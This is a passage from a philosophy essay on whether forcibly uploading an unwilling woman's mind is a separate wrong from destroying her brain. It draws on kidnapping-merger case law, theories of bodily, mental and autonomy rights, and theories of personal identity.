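Criminal courts have had to answer a similar question about bodies. Robbers often move their victims by force, for instance from a bank counter into a back room, and courts must decide whether this is kidnapping as well as robbery.

Early on 31 December 1961, two armed men got into a couple's car outside their home on Fifth Avenue in New York. One drove the couple 27 blocks over 20 minutes while the other took their jewellery and cash. Juries could convict such robbers of kidnapping as well as robbery, because the state defined kidnapping broadly enough to cover almost any confinement. The minimum sentence for kidnapping was 20 years to life. In *People v. Levy* (1965), New York's highest court threw out the kidnapping convictions by four votes to three and left the robbery convictions in place. Bergan wrote the majority opinion.

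Bergan's test was whether the restraint was incidental to another crime or a kidnapping in the ordinary sense of the word. He wrote that the drive was not essentially different from tying up a victim in a bank and moving him to another room. He contrasted it with an earlier case in which robbers took one victim to another state as a hostage and held him long after the robbery was over. In that case, the robbery and the kidnapping were separate crimes. The dissenting judges thought that the law existed partly to deter criminals from holding victims in order to get away safely, and that the decision would encourage this.

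Jones (1976), in *People v. Cassidy*, stated the rule more precisely. A kidnapping merges into another crime if the culprit could not have committed that crime without the acts that make up the kidnapping, and if it would be unfair to hold him separately responsible for those acts. Jones compared this to an attempt merging into the completed crime, though he thought the comparison imperfect. He also recognised an exception for means so grave, or even horrendous, that they should count as a separate crime. By then, second-degree kidnapping carried no heavier penalty than first-degree robbery or rape, but the court kept the rule because it also objected to multiple convictions for what was really one crime.

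California courts once held that any forcible movement was kidnapping, whatever the distance. Two men who robbed and raped women in their homes had made three of them walk about 18 feet, 5 or 6 feet, and 30 feet, and a jury sentenced the men to death for these movements. Mosk (1969), writing for the state's highest court in *People v. Daniels*, reversed the kidnapping convictions. He held that the kidnapping law did not cover movements that are merely incidental to a robbery and do not substantially increase the risk of harm beyond what the robbery already involves. The same court explained in *People v. Timmons* that this means the risk of significant physical injury, so an increased risk of being robbed doesn't count.

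To apply these tests to Ana, we first have to decide which wrong might merge into the other. The kidnapping comparison suggests asking whether moving her mind was incidental to destroying her brain. On Bergan's test it was not, because the clinic destroyed her brain in order to upload her, whereas the robbers drove the couple around in order to rob them. If either wrong merges into the other, the destruction merges into the transfer, which is the opposite of what someone who thinks only the body matters would expect.

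Parties can also dispute in court which offence was incidental to the other. In a case reported by the New York Appellate Digest (2024), the prosecution argued that a kidnapping should not merge into menacing, because any menacing was incidental to the kidnapping. The appeal court could not rule on this argument because the trial court had not ruled on it.

Half of Jones's test favours merging the destruction into the transfer, because with a destructive scanner the clinic could not have moved Ana without destroying her brain. The other half is whether it would be unfair to hold the clinic separately responsible for the destruction, and that is hard to believe about something as serious as destroying a person's brain. The exception for grave means also weighs against merger. It covers "alternative or optional means", so it applies most clearly if the clinic had a non-destructive scanner available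 and used the destructive one because it was cheaper. If no other scanner existed, someone could argue that the clinic committed one crime, a forced transfer of an especially bad kind.

Courts also consider timing. According to the New York Appellate Digest's *Under the Facts, the Attempted Kidnapping Conviction Merged with the Sexual Abuse* (2017), they generally find merger where the restraint and the other crime are "essentially simultaneous". A destructive scanner cuts and records the brain section by section, so those two acts are essentially simultaneous. But the clinic might wait ten years before it starts the emulation, and if timing decided the matter, that delay would turn one wrong into two. It seems more plausible that courts use timing as evidence of whether an act had any significance apart from the main crime.

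Ana's transfer meets only one of the two parts of Mosk's test. It was more than incidental to the destruction, because it was what the clinic wanted. But it did not increase the risk of physical injury, because someone whose brain is in slices cannot be physically injured further. In a later case before the California Supreme Court, prosecutors argued that a kidnapping conviction should fail only if the movement was both merely incidental and no more dangerous. Ana's transfer counts as a separate crime on that reading, but not if the movement must be both more than incidental and more dangerous.

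The first of these answers is less secure than it seems, because a culprit can want to move someone and still commit no separate kidnapping. Mosk discusses an earlier case in which strikers chased and dragged farm workers who had refused to join them. The strikers mainly wanted to get the workers out of their camp, so they wanted the movement for its own sake. The court still dismissed the kidnapping charges and held that the movement was incidental to an assault and a riot.

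Mosk's requirement of added danger is a larger problem for the comparison, because a harmless transfer adds no danger by definition and so can never meet it. The requirement can be sensible in criminal law where a conviction may bring a death sentence, but applying it here means assuming an answer to the moral question of whether an act can be wrong without causing harm.

The courts were also deciding what legislators meant and how many convictions were fair, so neither decision shows that the victims had only one complaint. The couple on Fifth Avenue could surely object to the drive as well as the theft. Bergan argued that such restraints had long been treated as parts of other crimes, and the usual punishment for armed robbery presumably already takes account of them. Destructive uploading has no usual punishment yet. Anyone treating it as a single offence would first have to decide how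 serious it was, which would mean considering both what happened to Ana's body and where her mind ended up.

### One right or two

The man who asked about building a duplicate held that information is what matters in a person. He said that if someone makes a perfect duplicate and kills the original, the person was killed and also survived. He did not care about the loss of the original body as such. He also insisted that a person's wishes have no bearing on whether she survives, so if scanning kills her, it does so whether or not she wanted to die.

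His opponent answered that wishes had "everything to do with it", because people who shared this view might use it to justify scanning others by force, perhaps on the pretext that uploads waste fewer resources. This led to the question about forced scanning, which the man opposed only because the people scanned would not have chosen it. He was even willing to have the procedure described to people considering it as the death of one body and the creation of another, though he did not think this description captured anything important.

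This objection applies equally to a forced scan that leaves the body dormant and unharmed, so it supports the claim that forced transfer can be wrong on its own. But it gives only one reason to condemn a forced destructive scan, which is that someone overrode the person's choice.

If choice is all that matters, the man is right to object equally to denying people the procedure. But moving Ana after she says no differs from turning away her cousin, who wants to go, because turning the cousin away leaves the cousin's mind where it was. A government that forbids a willing clinic to serve the cousin is a harder case, because it blocks something both sides want. Someone who thinks forcing Ana is worse than refusing her cousin can't appeal to the value of choice alone. They also have to say that Ana has a right to keep others from moving her mind, and that her cousin has no similar right to make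 others move hers.

Even if Ana has such a right, a critic can still deny that there are two wrongs. Mill's sentence about sovereignty covers body and mind together, and *Beyond the Harm Principle* describes a single "sphere of action in which you are answerable only to yourself". On this view, as on some versions of self-ownership, Ana has one right over herself. The clinic infringed it by making a decision that was hers to make, and "they destroyed my body" and "they moved my mind" describe two ways in which it did so. Treating these as two wrongs would count the same infringement twice.

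The critic is right that some lists of wrongs count the same thing more than once. If Ana complains that the clinic ignored her refusal, moved her mind and destroyed her brain, she counts the refusal three times, because it is also what makes the other two acts wrong. But there may still have been more than one wrong, because someone can infringe the same right twice, as a man does when he robs his neighbour on Monday and again on Tuesday.

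The critic can reply that the thief acted twice and the clinic acted once. The clinic does act once in a destructive scan, but it acts twice if it moves Ana on Monday and burns her dormant body on Tuesday. If the second case involves two infringements, it would be surprising if the clinic could reduce them to one by buying a machine that does both at once. The critic might accept this and say that by using the machine, the clinic commits one infringement that is larger than either would have been. That leaves little to disagree about, because "two wrongs" and "one larger wrong" both imply that Ana has more to complain about than if the clinic had kept her body.

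The number of complaints is a poor guide to how much blame the clinic deserves. Pruss (2018), in *Avoiding double counting of culpabilities*, imagines that Alice and Bob each hire a hitman to kill a rich uncle for the inheritance. Both hitmen run off with the money. Alice has an uncle, but Bob is misinformed and has none. Pruss finds it plausible that Alice committed two wrongs, one against her conscience and one against her uncle, while Bob committed only the first kind. Yet Bob tried to do just what Alice tried to do, and it is hard to believe he is less to blame because his uncle doesn't exist. Similarly, a clinic that means to destroy Ana's body but fails because of a power cut may be as much to blame as one that succeeds, though Ana has less to complain about.

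If one right covers both body and mind, as the critic holds, the clinic infringes it even when it moves Ana's mind and leaves her body unharmed. The critic therefore agrees that forced transfer can be a wrong without any destruction, and disagrees only about whether the destruction, when it happens, is a second wrong or part of the same one. Someone who denies that the move alone wrongs Ana would have to argue that her right covers only her body.

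## Which right a forced transfer infringes

Whether Ana's right covers only her body depends on which right it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists seven of the reasons philosophers have proposed for why doctors must ask before they treat: protection, autonomy, the prevention of abuse, trust, self-ownership, non-domination and personal integrity. Some are little help here. Protection matters less when the procedure does no harm, and the need for trust explains why society wants a consent rule better than it explains how the clinic wronged Ana. Four rights look more promising: those against bodily trespass, to self-ownership, to mental integrity and to personal autonomy.

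### Bodily trespass

Douglas starts with a simple definition of bodily trespass and revises it whenever a case shows that it is too narrow or too broad. On the first definition, one person trespasses on another's body if and only if he touches it and she is a "non-liable target", meaning that she has a right against bodily interference and has neither waived it (for instance, by consenting) nor forfeited it (for instance, by doing wrong). Assaults and unwanted operations both count as trespass on this definition.

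In *Radiation Burns*, Aroha burns Bram by exposing him to high-energy electromagnetic radiation. She seems to trespass on his body, but she doesn't clearly touch him. We could stretch the word "touch" to cover hitting someone with rays, but it would be much harder to make it cover a woman who damages her sleeping guest's organs by sucking the oxygen out of his room. Douglas counts removing the oxygen as a trespass even in *Beneficial Oxygen Deprivation*, where it cures the guest, so the trespass doesn't depend on damage. He therefore adds altering someone's bodily states as a second way to trespass.

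This makes the definition too broad. If you wave your hand near a woman's arm and the hairs quiver, you have altered her body without trespassing on it, so Douglas requires the alteration to be significant. But in *Lion on the Loose*, Ingrid knows that a lion is roaming the neighbourhood and wants Jarvis to be ready to run. She tells him the truth, and his stress hormones spike. That is a significant change in his body, yet Ingrid doesn't seem to have trespassed on it. She would have if she had caused the same spike by stimulating his adrenal glands with a magnetic field. Douglas concludes that it matters which processes inside the target produce the change. On his final "minimal" account, A trespasses on B's body if and only if B is a non-liable target and either:

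1. A touches B's body, or
2. A significantly alters B's bodily states by non-psychological means.

A destructive scan meets both conditions. Gradual replacement meets the first as soon as a device attaches to one of Ana's neurons, because Douglas sets no minimum size for touching. However, replacing a single neuron may be too small a change to count as significant.

The case is harder if the staff halt Ana's brain without damaging it and start the emulation while her body lies dormant. If they could halt the brain with a magnetic field, they wouldn't have to touch her. Halting it is still a significant alteration by non-psychological means, so it is a trespass. But it isn't clear that this trespass accounts for what the clinic did by moving her.

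Suppose a man carries a sleeping woman out of her house, puts her to bed in an identical house next door, and leaves her own house as he found it. Her rights over the house explain why he should not have entered it, but not why he should not have carried her out. If Ana is related to her body as the woman is to her house, a right over her body does not explain her main complaint about being transferred out of it.

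Someone who thinks of a mind as an activity of the brain will reject this comparison, because on that view nothing left Ana's skull. The clinic stopped a process in her brain and started a similar one in a computer, and only the first act altered her body. If the staff halt her brain for a month, they trespass on her body in the same way whether or not they run her mind on a computer during that time. So if running her mind gives her a further complaint, bodily trespass doesn't explain it.

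Douglas recognises that his account may be too narrow. In one of his cases, Kira makes a sleeping man's foot twitch by flashing lights that he registers subconsciously through his closed eyelids. Under the minimal account, this isn't a trespass, because the lights work partly through perception. Yet it seems arbitrary to treat it differently from using magnets on his leg muscles. The account also implies that a clinic would not trespass on Ana's body if it halted her brain with flashing lights.

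One remedy is to include bodily changes caused by processes insensitive to the target's reasons, but a woman's perfume may attract her date through such a process. Another is to include changes that are hard to resist, but Jarvis can't easily resist the effect of hearing about a lion. Douglas leaves the problem unsolved. It matters little for Ana, because halting her brain with lights would be a trespass on either of these broader accounts, and neither would cover starting the emulation.

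A non-destructive copy is harder to explain as a bodily trespass. If the scanner reads Ana's brain from outside her skull and leaves no significant trace, the staff have neither touched her nor altered her enough for it to count as one. Archard (2008), in *Informed Consent*, suggests another basis for her complaint. In his main example, someone harmlessly and painlessly slips a swab into a sleeping person's open mouth. Archard considers this a bodily trespass, and he considers using the saliva to obtain DNA information without permission a separate wrong, normally a breach of privacy or confidentiality. A scan also collects information, so Ana could object to what the clinic did with it even if collecting it involved no trespass.

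Archard thinks that bodily trespass is a basic wrong that respect for autonomy doesn't explain, but he admits that it remains obscure why it is wrong. He also says that the location of the trespass matters greatly, because parts of the body differ in sensitivity and in their significance for the person. The brain feels no pain when a surgeon cuts it, so if trespassing on Ana's brain is especially serious, that is presumably because of its connection to her mind. Even someone who bases Ana's complaint on her body may therefore need to consider her mind to explain how serious the trespass is.

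### Self-ownership

Ana might instead say that the clinic interfered with something that belongs to her. In *The Realm of Rights*, Judith Jarvis Thomson treats claims against bodily intrusion as property claims. As Archard reports, she calls people's bodies their First Property and everything else they own their Second Property. Vallentyne, in *Libertarianism, Self-Ownership and Consensual Killing*, compares self-ownership to full ownership of a car. Owners may generally destroy their cars or have someone else do it, and he argues for a similar view about people and their lives. This fits the cases we have considered so far, since a clinic that destructively scans Ana with her consent resembles a scrapyard she has hired, while one that does so against her will resembles a stranger who crushes her car.

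Some philosophers find the idea of owning oneself incoherent. The philosopher G. A. Cohen attributes to Kant the argument that only persons can own things and that persons cannot also be things. As Cohen points out, this assumes that only things can be owned, which is the point in dispute. Others worry that if people own themselves, they would be entitled to sell themselves. Archard replies that ownership is a bundle of separate rights, so Ana could have the right to exclude others without the right to sell.

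A forced transfer also raises the question of what Ana owns. If she owns her substrate, the brain that the clinic cut up or halted, then her complaint is about her body again. According to Archard, Thomson holds that a person's body is her First Property because she *is* her body. But if a forced transfer can move Ana from her body to a computer, she is not identical to that body, and Thomson's reason for saying that she owns it fails.

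If whoever owns a substrate decides what runs on it, and the clinic owns the computer, then the clinic can also decide whether to keep running Ana after the transfer. She neither made nor bought the computer, so the only reason to say it becomes hers when she wakes up in it is that her mind now depends on it, and that reason doesn't come from ordinary property.

Perhaps Ana owns the pattern instead, meaning the organisation of memories, traits and abilities that the clinic records and reproduces. Copying a pattern doesn't deprive its owner of it, so her right would be more like copyright than like ownership of a car. That right would explain what is wrong with all four procedures, because each reproduces the pattern without permission. It would even cover a forced copy that leaves her brain untouched.

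However, treating a mind's pattern as property has strange consequences. In Chalmers's example of the copied man, BioDave and DigiDave begin with the same pattern. If it belongs only to BioDave, he seems to own, or at least have a veto over, another conscious being. If it belongs to both, each might be able to stop the other from backing up his mind or moving to a new computer. Each man's pattern also changes whenever he learns something, so the two patterns soon differ.

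A defender could say that Ana owns herself and has rights over whatever makes her up at the time, including both the substrate and the pattern. This avoids making DigiDave anyone else's property. It also makes the analogy with property less useful, because Ana's rights now follow from facts about persons, and we can't learn what they are by asking what owners may do with cars or manuscripts.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asks why people shouldn't be allowed to cross each other's boundaries whenever they pay full compensation. A harmless transfer is in effect fully compensated, since Ana ends up as well off as she would have been without it. Part of Nozick's answer is that full compensation leaves the owner no better off and gives all the gains to the person who crossed the boundary, whereas an owner who can refuse may bargain for a share.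 So Ana has a complaint even if the clinic did her no harm, because it denied her the chance to refuse and bargain.

But no payment would have answered Ana's objection. Archard argues similarly that if rape were wrong only because it takes something that belongs to the victim, it would be a kind of "violent borrowing", wrong for the same reason as taking her car without asking. He thinks this misses what the assault means to her. Self-ownership explains why Ana may refuse, but it makes her refusal too much like a refusal to lend a car.

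### Mental integrity

If Ana's right over her body doesn't cover a forced transfer, she may have a separate right over her mind. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, understand this as a right against certain kinds of nonconsensual interference with the mind. They discuss a legal right, but their three reasons for it are moral, and some could also support a moral right. They don't commit to any of the three.

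The first reason appeals to intuition. A barista notices that a regular customer looks a little down and slips a mild, short-acting antidepressant into his coffee. Another notices that a customer is wheezing and slips in a similarly mild asthma drug. Both interfere with the customer's body to about the same degree, yet giving the antidepressant seems more seriously wrong, or wrong in a different way. Interference with the mind would explain the difference. It would also explain why hypnotising someone against her will is wrong, since the wrong doesn't seem to lie in the effects on her body.

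Douglas and Forsberg also appeal to consistency. Philosophers usually base rights over the body on self-ownership, personal sovereignty or the body's importance to a person's autonomy, and all of these seem to support rights over the mind as well. On many theories, the mind is more central to the self than the body is, so the case for mental integrity may even be stronger.

The remaining reason concerns technology. It may once have been unnecessary to protect the mind separately, because nobody could interfere much with it without interfering with the body, but this is changing. In one of their examples, your housemate creeps into your room and holds magnets just above your scalp to reduce the pain in a sore leg. She uses transcranial magnetic stimulation, which affects brain activity with a magnetic field. It works, and she never touches you. She seems to have acted wrongly, but Douglas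 and Forsberg doubt that a legal right to bodily integrity would cover it. (On Douglas's later account it might still be a bodily trespass, because the magnets may significantly alter the brain.)

In all these examples, the interference changes the victim's mind. The antidepressant improves the customer's mood, the magnets reduce your pain, and the hypnotist makes his victim think or want something new. A perfect transfer leaves Ana's memories, beliefs and desires as they were. She will be shocked when she learns where she is, but giving her accurate information doesn't infringe her mental integrity. If the clinic replaces her neurons gradually and never tells her, she won't even be shocked. A right against mental *alteration* therefore doesn't seem to cover a perfect forced transfer.

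Douglas and Forsberg imagine an intruder who injects a sleeping person with a tiny amount of sterile saline, which has no noticeable effect. They think he wrongs her, and more seriously than if he had only entered her bedroom. Touching is enough for bodily trespass, even without a significant change to the body. If rights over the mind are parallel, there should be a mental equivalent of touching, an interference that leaves the mind as it was, but it is not obvious what that would be.

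One candidate is the right not to have one's mind read without permission. *Rethinking Mental Integrity with Kant* (Højme, 2026) describes mental integrity as protection against nefarious access to brain states as well as against altering or manipulating them. On this view, a scan can infringe Ana's right even if it changes nothing, which would also explain her complaint about a non-destructive copy. But suppose Ana had agreed to a detailed scan so that her doctors could look for a tumour, and the clinic later used it to transfer her. The doctors had permission to access her brain states. She could object that the clinic used the scan for a purpose she hadn't agreed to, but that objection would be just as strong if the clinic had started a copy and left her where she was. Unauthorised access therefore doesn't explain what is wrong with moving Ana's mind, even though it explains what is wrong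 with reading and copying it.

The other candidate is control over the substrate, the thing a mind depends on. After the transfer, everything Ana thinks depends on a machine someone else chose, even if she thinks exactly what she would have thought anyway. It is reasonable to call this an interference with her mind, but that makes mental integrity a right over her substrate, and we then need to explain why she has authority over it when changing it makes no difference to her thoughts.

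The related idea of *cognitive liberty*, the freedom to control one's own mental processes, avoids part of the problem. Wrye Sententia, who helped to develop the idea, divides it into two principles: nobody should have to use technologies that interact directly with the brain, and nobody should be prevented from using them, as long as others are not harmed or endangered. The first principle applies whether or not the technology alters any thoughts, so it covers even a perfect forced upload. As it stands, it doesn't cover migration, because an upload has no brain. We could extend it to whatever a mind runs on, but we would still need to explain why the substrate should matter.

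A broad right to mental integrity could also cover too much. Douglas and Forsberg note that cafeteria staff might infringe it by putting healthy food at eye level or serving meals on smaller plates, as might designers who use endless newsfeeds to keep people online. A clinic's interference is much more extreme, but if an interference can infringe the right without altering anyone's mind, we need another way to distinguish forced transfer from the many harmless ways other people affect the conditions in which we think.

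### Autonomy as authorship of a life

Ana could complain about the decision itself. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Joseph Raz describes an autonomous person as part author of his own life. Autonomy requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. On this view, the clinic wronged Ana by deciding part of her life for her.

A harmless transfer challenges this view, particularly if it leaves all her later options open. Suppose the clinic keeps her body in good condition and will return her to it whenever she asks. She has the same mental abilities as before and at least as many options. The remaining question is whether the transfer violates her independence. Raz argues, in a passage that Archard discusses, that coercion and manipulation can be wrong even when their consequences are negligible. He explains that because such acts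 typically reduce people's options or distort their decisions, a social convention has given them a meaning beyond their effects.

Archard doubts that this makes trivial interferences serious. We can ask whether to keep the convention, and we don't generally judge other wrongs this way. A jibe that nobody notices doesn't become as serious as cruel abuse just because both are insults. Ana's case raises a further difficulty, because the clinic could secretly replace her neurons over several months without threatening her or distorting any of her decisions. It would be ignoring her refusal, but that isn't quite what we usually mean by coercion or manipulation.

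Archard's main objection is that autonomy matters in leading a life, so it deserves protection mainly when a decision is critical to how that life goes. Critical decisions, such as whom to marry or what career to follow, make a substantial and normally lasting difference to what someone can do or finds worthwhile. Choosing a dessert or the colour of one's curtains also exercises autonomy, but nobody needs a basic right to protect such choices. A harmless mouth swab doesn't interfere with any critical decision, so Archard thinks its victim should appeal to her authority over her body, not over how she lives.

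Ana can plausibly appeal to both. Archard himself counts amputating a limb as a major, life-changing decision, and exchanging one's whole body for a computer seems at least as important. Someone might believe that she should live and die as an animal among other animals, or want to keep her body and grow old in it with her husband. The clinic decides these matters for Ana even if she later has as much pleasure, friendship and success as she would have otherwise. People make choices about how they are embodied, and their embodiment is also a condition for making other choices.

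The offer to return Ana to her brain doesn't remove this complaint. Suppose a registrar secretly records her in the marriage register as a stranger's wife, and she can cancel the marriage with a signature. He hasn't touched her body or altered her mind, and she can still marry anyone she likes. But she has a more serious complaint than if he had misspelt her street, because he made a decision about her life that was hers to make. Cancelling the marriage doesn't change the fact that she was married to the stranger, just as returning her after a forced transfer doesn't change the fact that she left her brain.

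The argument from autonomy faces a serious problem. A sceptic will say that a marriage anyone can cancel with a signature is hardly a marriage, and the more easily Ana can undo the transfer, the less it seems to matter. We made the transfer harmless, undetectable and reversible to isolate the wrong, but this removed many of the features that make a decision critical. A secret gradual replacement doesn't change which projects Ana can pursue or, as long as she doesn't know about it, whether she finds them worthwhile. It affects her life only if what she is made of can matter to her when she can't tell the difference. Many people care about things they can't detect, such as whether their partners are faithful, so it isn't absurd to care about this. But someone who thinks that only experience matters won't accept that it can matter.

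Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, describes a form of autonomy that depends less on how important the decision is. He compares a person to a sovereign state whose domain includes her body, her privacy, her property and at least the vital decisions about her life. Within that domain, her consent is necessary and sufficient. A surgeon may not operate without it, and the state may not stop a willing surgeon from operating with it. On this account, a government would interfere with the domain of Ana's cousin, who wants to upload, if it forbade a willing clinic to serve him, but a clinic could turn him away without interfering.

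Feinberg says that sovereignty is all or nothing. A single foreign fishing boat infringes a state's sovereignty just as a squadron of jet fighters over the capital does, though less seriously. If the location of Ana's mind falls within her domain, the clinic infringes her right however smoothly the transfer goes. But we still have to decide where her domain ends. Feinberg suggests that liberals who don't want to defend trivial choices absolutely should draw the boundary around critical decisions alone. We would then have to ask again whether a transfer that changes nothing Ana can notice is critical.

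On Feinberg's preferred view, the right to decide is as basic as wellbeing and takes priority over it, so Ana's refusal settles the matter even if she would be happier as an upload. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* argues that Feinberg's case against paternalism fails and that nobody else has a successful one. That might matter if the clinic had moved Ana to improve her life, but paternalists override people's choices for their own good, so they have no reason to support a transfer that does her no good. Anyone who gives autonomy even a little weight of its own can object to the transfer, since there is no benefit to Ana to weigh against her refusal. Only someone who values autonomy purely as a means to wellbeing would find nothing to object to.

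### Morphological freedom

In *Morphological Freedom*, Sandberg (2013) defends a right to modify one's body as one wishes, including a right not to change it. He argues that rights to life and freedom would mean little if other people could control our bodies, and that freedom over our bodies includes freedom to modify them. This is a negative right, so nobody may force a change on Ana or prevent one she wants, but nobody has to help her make one.

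This right seems to fit her case, because she only has to show that the clinic changed her physical form against her will, not that it damaged her body, owned something of hers or altered her thoughts. Sandberg also applies the right to changes that many people would consider improvements. He imagines a government official who wants to cure disabled people to save money. Many of them would welcome a cure, but others see their disability as part of who they are, and he concludes that forcing a cure on them would attack their dignity and violate their autonomy and self-image. An official who wanted to upload people because uploads use fewer resources would make a similar mistake.

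An imposed cure differs from Ana's transfer because it changes what someone can do and how she experiences the world. The example shows that an imposed improvement can be wrong, but not that a change without noticeable effects is wrong. Sandberg's derivation has the same limitation. He says that someone who can threaten or coerce our bodies can force us to obey, and that changes to our bodies can affect our pursuit of happiness. A reliable transfer that leaves Ana as happy and free as before has neither effect, so his arguments support a general rule against forced changes more clearly than they support Ana's complaint about this transfer.

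Sandberg, in *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, acknowledges that we can't say much about the right's limits until we know what it rests on. He discusses human nature, people's interests and their autonomy as possible foundations. If the right protects Ana's interests, a harmless transfer may not infringe it, unless she has an interest in deciding the matter herself. If it protects her autonomy, we return to the question of whether her embodiment is important enough for autonomy to cover. Morphological freedom is a good name for the choice the clinic took from Ana, but it doesn't independently explain why that choice was hers.

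### The rights compared

The table shows which procedures infringe each right when someone carries them out on Ana after she has refused. The row for autonomy includes morphological freedom. The table also includes the non-destructive copy, which isn't a forced transfer, for comparison.

| Right | Destructive scan | Gradual replacement | Non-destructive copy | Migration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily trespass | Yes. The staff cut up her brain. | Yes. Devices touch and replace her neurons. | No, if the scanner neither touches her nor significantly alters her body. | No, unless a computer can count as her body. |
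| Self-ownership | Yes. The brain is hers. | Yes. The neurons are hers. | Only if she owns the pattern. | Only if she owns the computer or the pattern. |
| Mental integrity | Yes, if unauthorised access is enough. | Yes, if unauthorised access or changing the substrate is enough. | Yes, if unauthorised access is enough. | Yes, if unauthorised access or changing the substrate is enough. |
| Autonomy | Yes. The clinic decides how she will be embodied. | Yes, if embodiment matters even when she can't notice a change. | Doubtful. Her own embodiment stays the same. | Yes, if her choice of computer is important enough. |

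The right against bodily trespass is the most secure basis for an objection where it applies, because most people already accept that others may not touch or cut them without permission. But it covers only what the staff do to Ana's body. Self-ownership covers more if she owns her pattern, though it then raises awkward questions about who owns a copy.

The right to mental integrity can cover every procedure if we interpret it broadly enough. However, access to a mind explains only the complaint about reading and copying it. To explain the complaint about moving it, we have to say that changing a mind's substrate interferes with it even if every thought stays the same. The most natural reason to say this is that a person has authority over where her mind runs, which is already a claim about autonomy.

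Autonomy therefore best explains what all forced transfers have in common. It doesn't clearly cover the non-destructive copy, but this matters little, since nobody moves Ana in that case and she may have a separate complaint about the use of her information. The explanation requires us to treat embodiment as part of leading a life, not just as a means to it. It also leaves open whether trivial moves infringe autonomy. Suppose an operator moves an upload between two identical machines in the same room. A strict follower of Feinberg who counts the choice of machine as part of the upload's domain must say that the operator infringes the upload's right. Someone who thinks autonomy protects only critical decisions can deny this, but may then have to deny that an undetectable gradual replacement infringes Ana's autonomy.

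Autonomy also doesn't explain why it seems wrong to transfer a baby or a man with advanced dementia without good reason, even if the transfer does no harm. Neither can consent, and they may have no plans about how to be embodied. Douglas allows that someone who has lost the capacity for autonomy can still have a right against bodily interference, and Højme proposes basing mental integrity on human dignity partly to include people with little or no autonomy.

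We could combine the rights. *The foundations of informed consent and bodily self-sovereignty* does this for medical consent, joining autonomy and non-domination with self-ownership and personal integrity. Combining them would cover more people and procedures than autonomy alone, but the explanation would change from case to case. The baby's complaint would be about interference with his body or mind, while Ana's would also be about a decision the clinic took from her.

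## Whether the wrong depends on the person surviving

Ana's complaint so far has assumed that she is the person in the computer. If somebody else wakes up there, the clinic has not transferred Ana, and what it did to her is quite possibly worse than a forced transfer.

Someone can grant that the person in the computer is as conscious as Ana ever was and still deny that she is Ana. Olson makes this point by analogy in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, saying that even if there could be gods, it wouldn't follow that any of us could become one.

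### Who wakes up in the computer

The most popular theories of personal identity rely on psychological continuity. On the simplest versions, a later person is Ana if her mental states depend on Ana's in much the way Ana's states today depend on yesterday's. The upload meets this condition, so on these theories Ana survives the destructive scan. She is then the same person who refused, and she can complain that the clinic moved her.

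The simple form can't be quite right, because technicians could start the emulation on two computers. Both resulting people would be continuous with Ana, but they can't both be her, since they are two people and she is one. Defenders usually add that continuity preserves a person only if it doesn't branch. Ana then survives if a technician starts one emulation but ceases to exist if he starts two, even though the second has no effect on the first. Olson reports the standard objection that this requirement is arbitrary. The requirement also makes it hard to say what the clinic did to Ana, because whether it moved her or ended her existence depends on whether someone started the emulation on another computer.

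Nozick's closest-continuer theory (1981) includes such comparisons. Ana is whichever later candidate has the closest connection to her, provided it is close enough. *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?* (Brown 2024) defends a version that counts psychological, biological and spatiotemporal connections without making any of them essential. After a destructive scan, the upload is the only candidate, so Ana survives as the upload. After a non-destructive copy, the woman in the old body has the biological connection as well as the psychological one, so Ana stays where she was. Brown concedes that ruling out branching is arbitrary, but thinks the theory gives the right answers about hard cases such as amnesia and brain transplants. The theory implies that the clinic moved Ana partly by destroying her brain, because she would have stayed in it if the staff had left it working.

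Olson finds it more plausible that we are biological organisms. A scan may leave an organism unharmed, injure it or kill it, but it doesn't move the organism. Olson points out that you can't send a shoe by telegraph, and he thinks the same is true of any material thing, including a person. On this view, the clinic killed Ana when it fixed and sliced her brain, and then created a new woman who seems to remember refusing. The new woman can't complain of being moved, because she has never been anywhere else. She might complain that the staff let her believe she was Ana, but the main complaint belongs to Ana, who is dead. The result is the same if we are brains, since the brain doesn't go into the computer either.

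A fax machine sends information, which another machine uses to mark a different sheet of paper. Uploading also sends information, so Goldwater (2021) argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that a mind can be uploaded only if it is an abstract object, like a novel, and not a particular thing, like a painting. A novel survives the burning of one copy if there are others, but a painting doesn't survive as a photograph of itself. If Ana is like the painting, the clinic destroyed her and kept a record. If she is like the novel, she survives, because the clinic destroyed one instance of her and made another.

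Olson objects that abstract objects don't change, whereas a person falls asleep and wakes up. Goldwater replies that an author can revise a novel itself, not just a copy of it. One could equally say that the author has written a second, very similar novel, so the reply isn't decisive. Goldwater claims only that uploading requires minds to be abstract, not that they are.

Chalmers argues for survival without treating minds as abstract. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of a man's brain with working silicon circuits each month. He seems to survive every step, so he survives all hundred. Speeding up the process shouldn't matter, and at the limit it becomes an instant destructive upload, so he should survive that too. Goldwater denies that the two procedures are of the same kind. Replacing parts inside a skull sends nothing out of it, just as replacing a sheet of paper bit by bit doesn't fax it to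 anyone. If that is right, a clinic that gradually replaced Ana's neurons inside her head without permission rebuilt her but did not transfer her, though she could still object to her new substrate.

### If identity is not what matters

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that much less depends on these questions than people suppose. In his teletransporter example, a machine puts a traveller to sleep, takes her body apart and records its composition. It sends the record to Mars, where another machine builds an identical body from local matter. The person on Mars remembers stepping into the machine. Either the traveller has reached Mars, or she is dead and a replica has taken her place.

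Parfit argues that the choice is less important than it looks, using a different operation that Brown recounts. Surgeons put each half of your brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with your memories and character. People have lived with half a brain, so either transplant alone would apparently have saved you. You can't be both patients, and there is no reason to say you are one rather than the other. But it would be strange to consider the operation as bad as death when both transplants succeeded. Parfit concludes that what we have reason to care about is the psychological relation between ourselves and later people, which he calls relation R. This relation isn't identity, because it can hold between one person and two others.

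If Parfit is right, Ana may have ceased to exist without losing much that she had a selfish reason to care about. Calling the scan a killing would then exaggerate her loss, and her complaint would have to rest mainly on her refusal. The upload might be able to make that complaint on Ana's behalf. Olson notes that if a relation gives us reason to care about a future person, it may also make her responsible for what we do now and entitled to compensation for it. The clinic might then owe the upload compensation even if she isn't strictly Ana.

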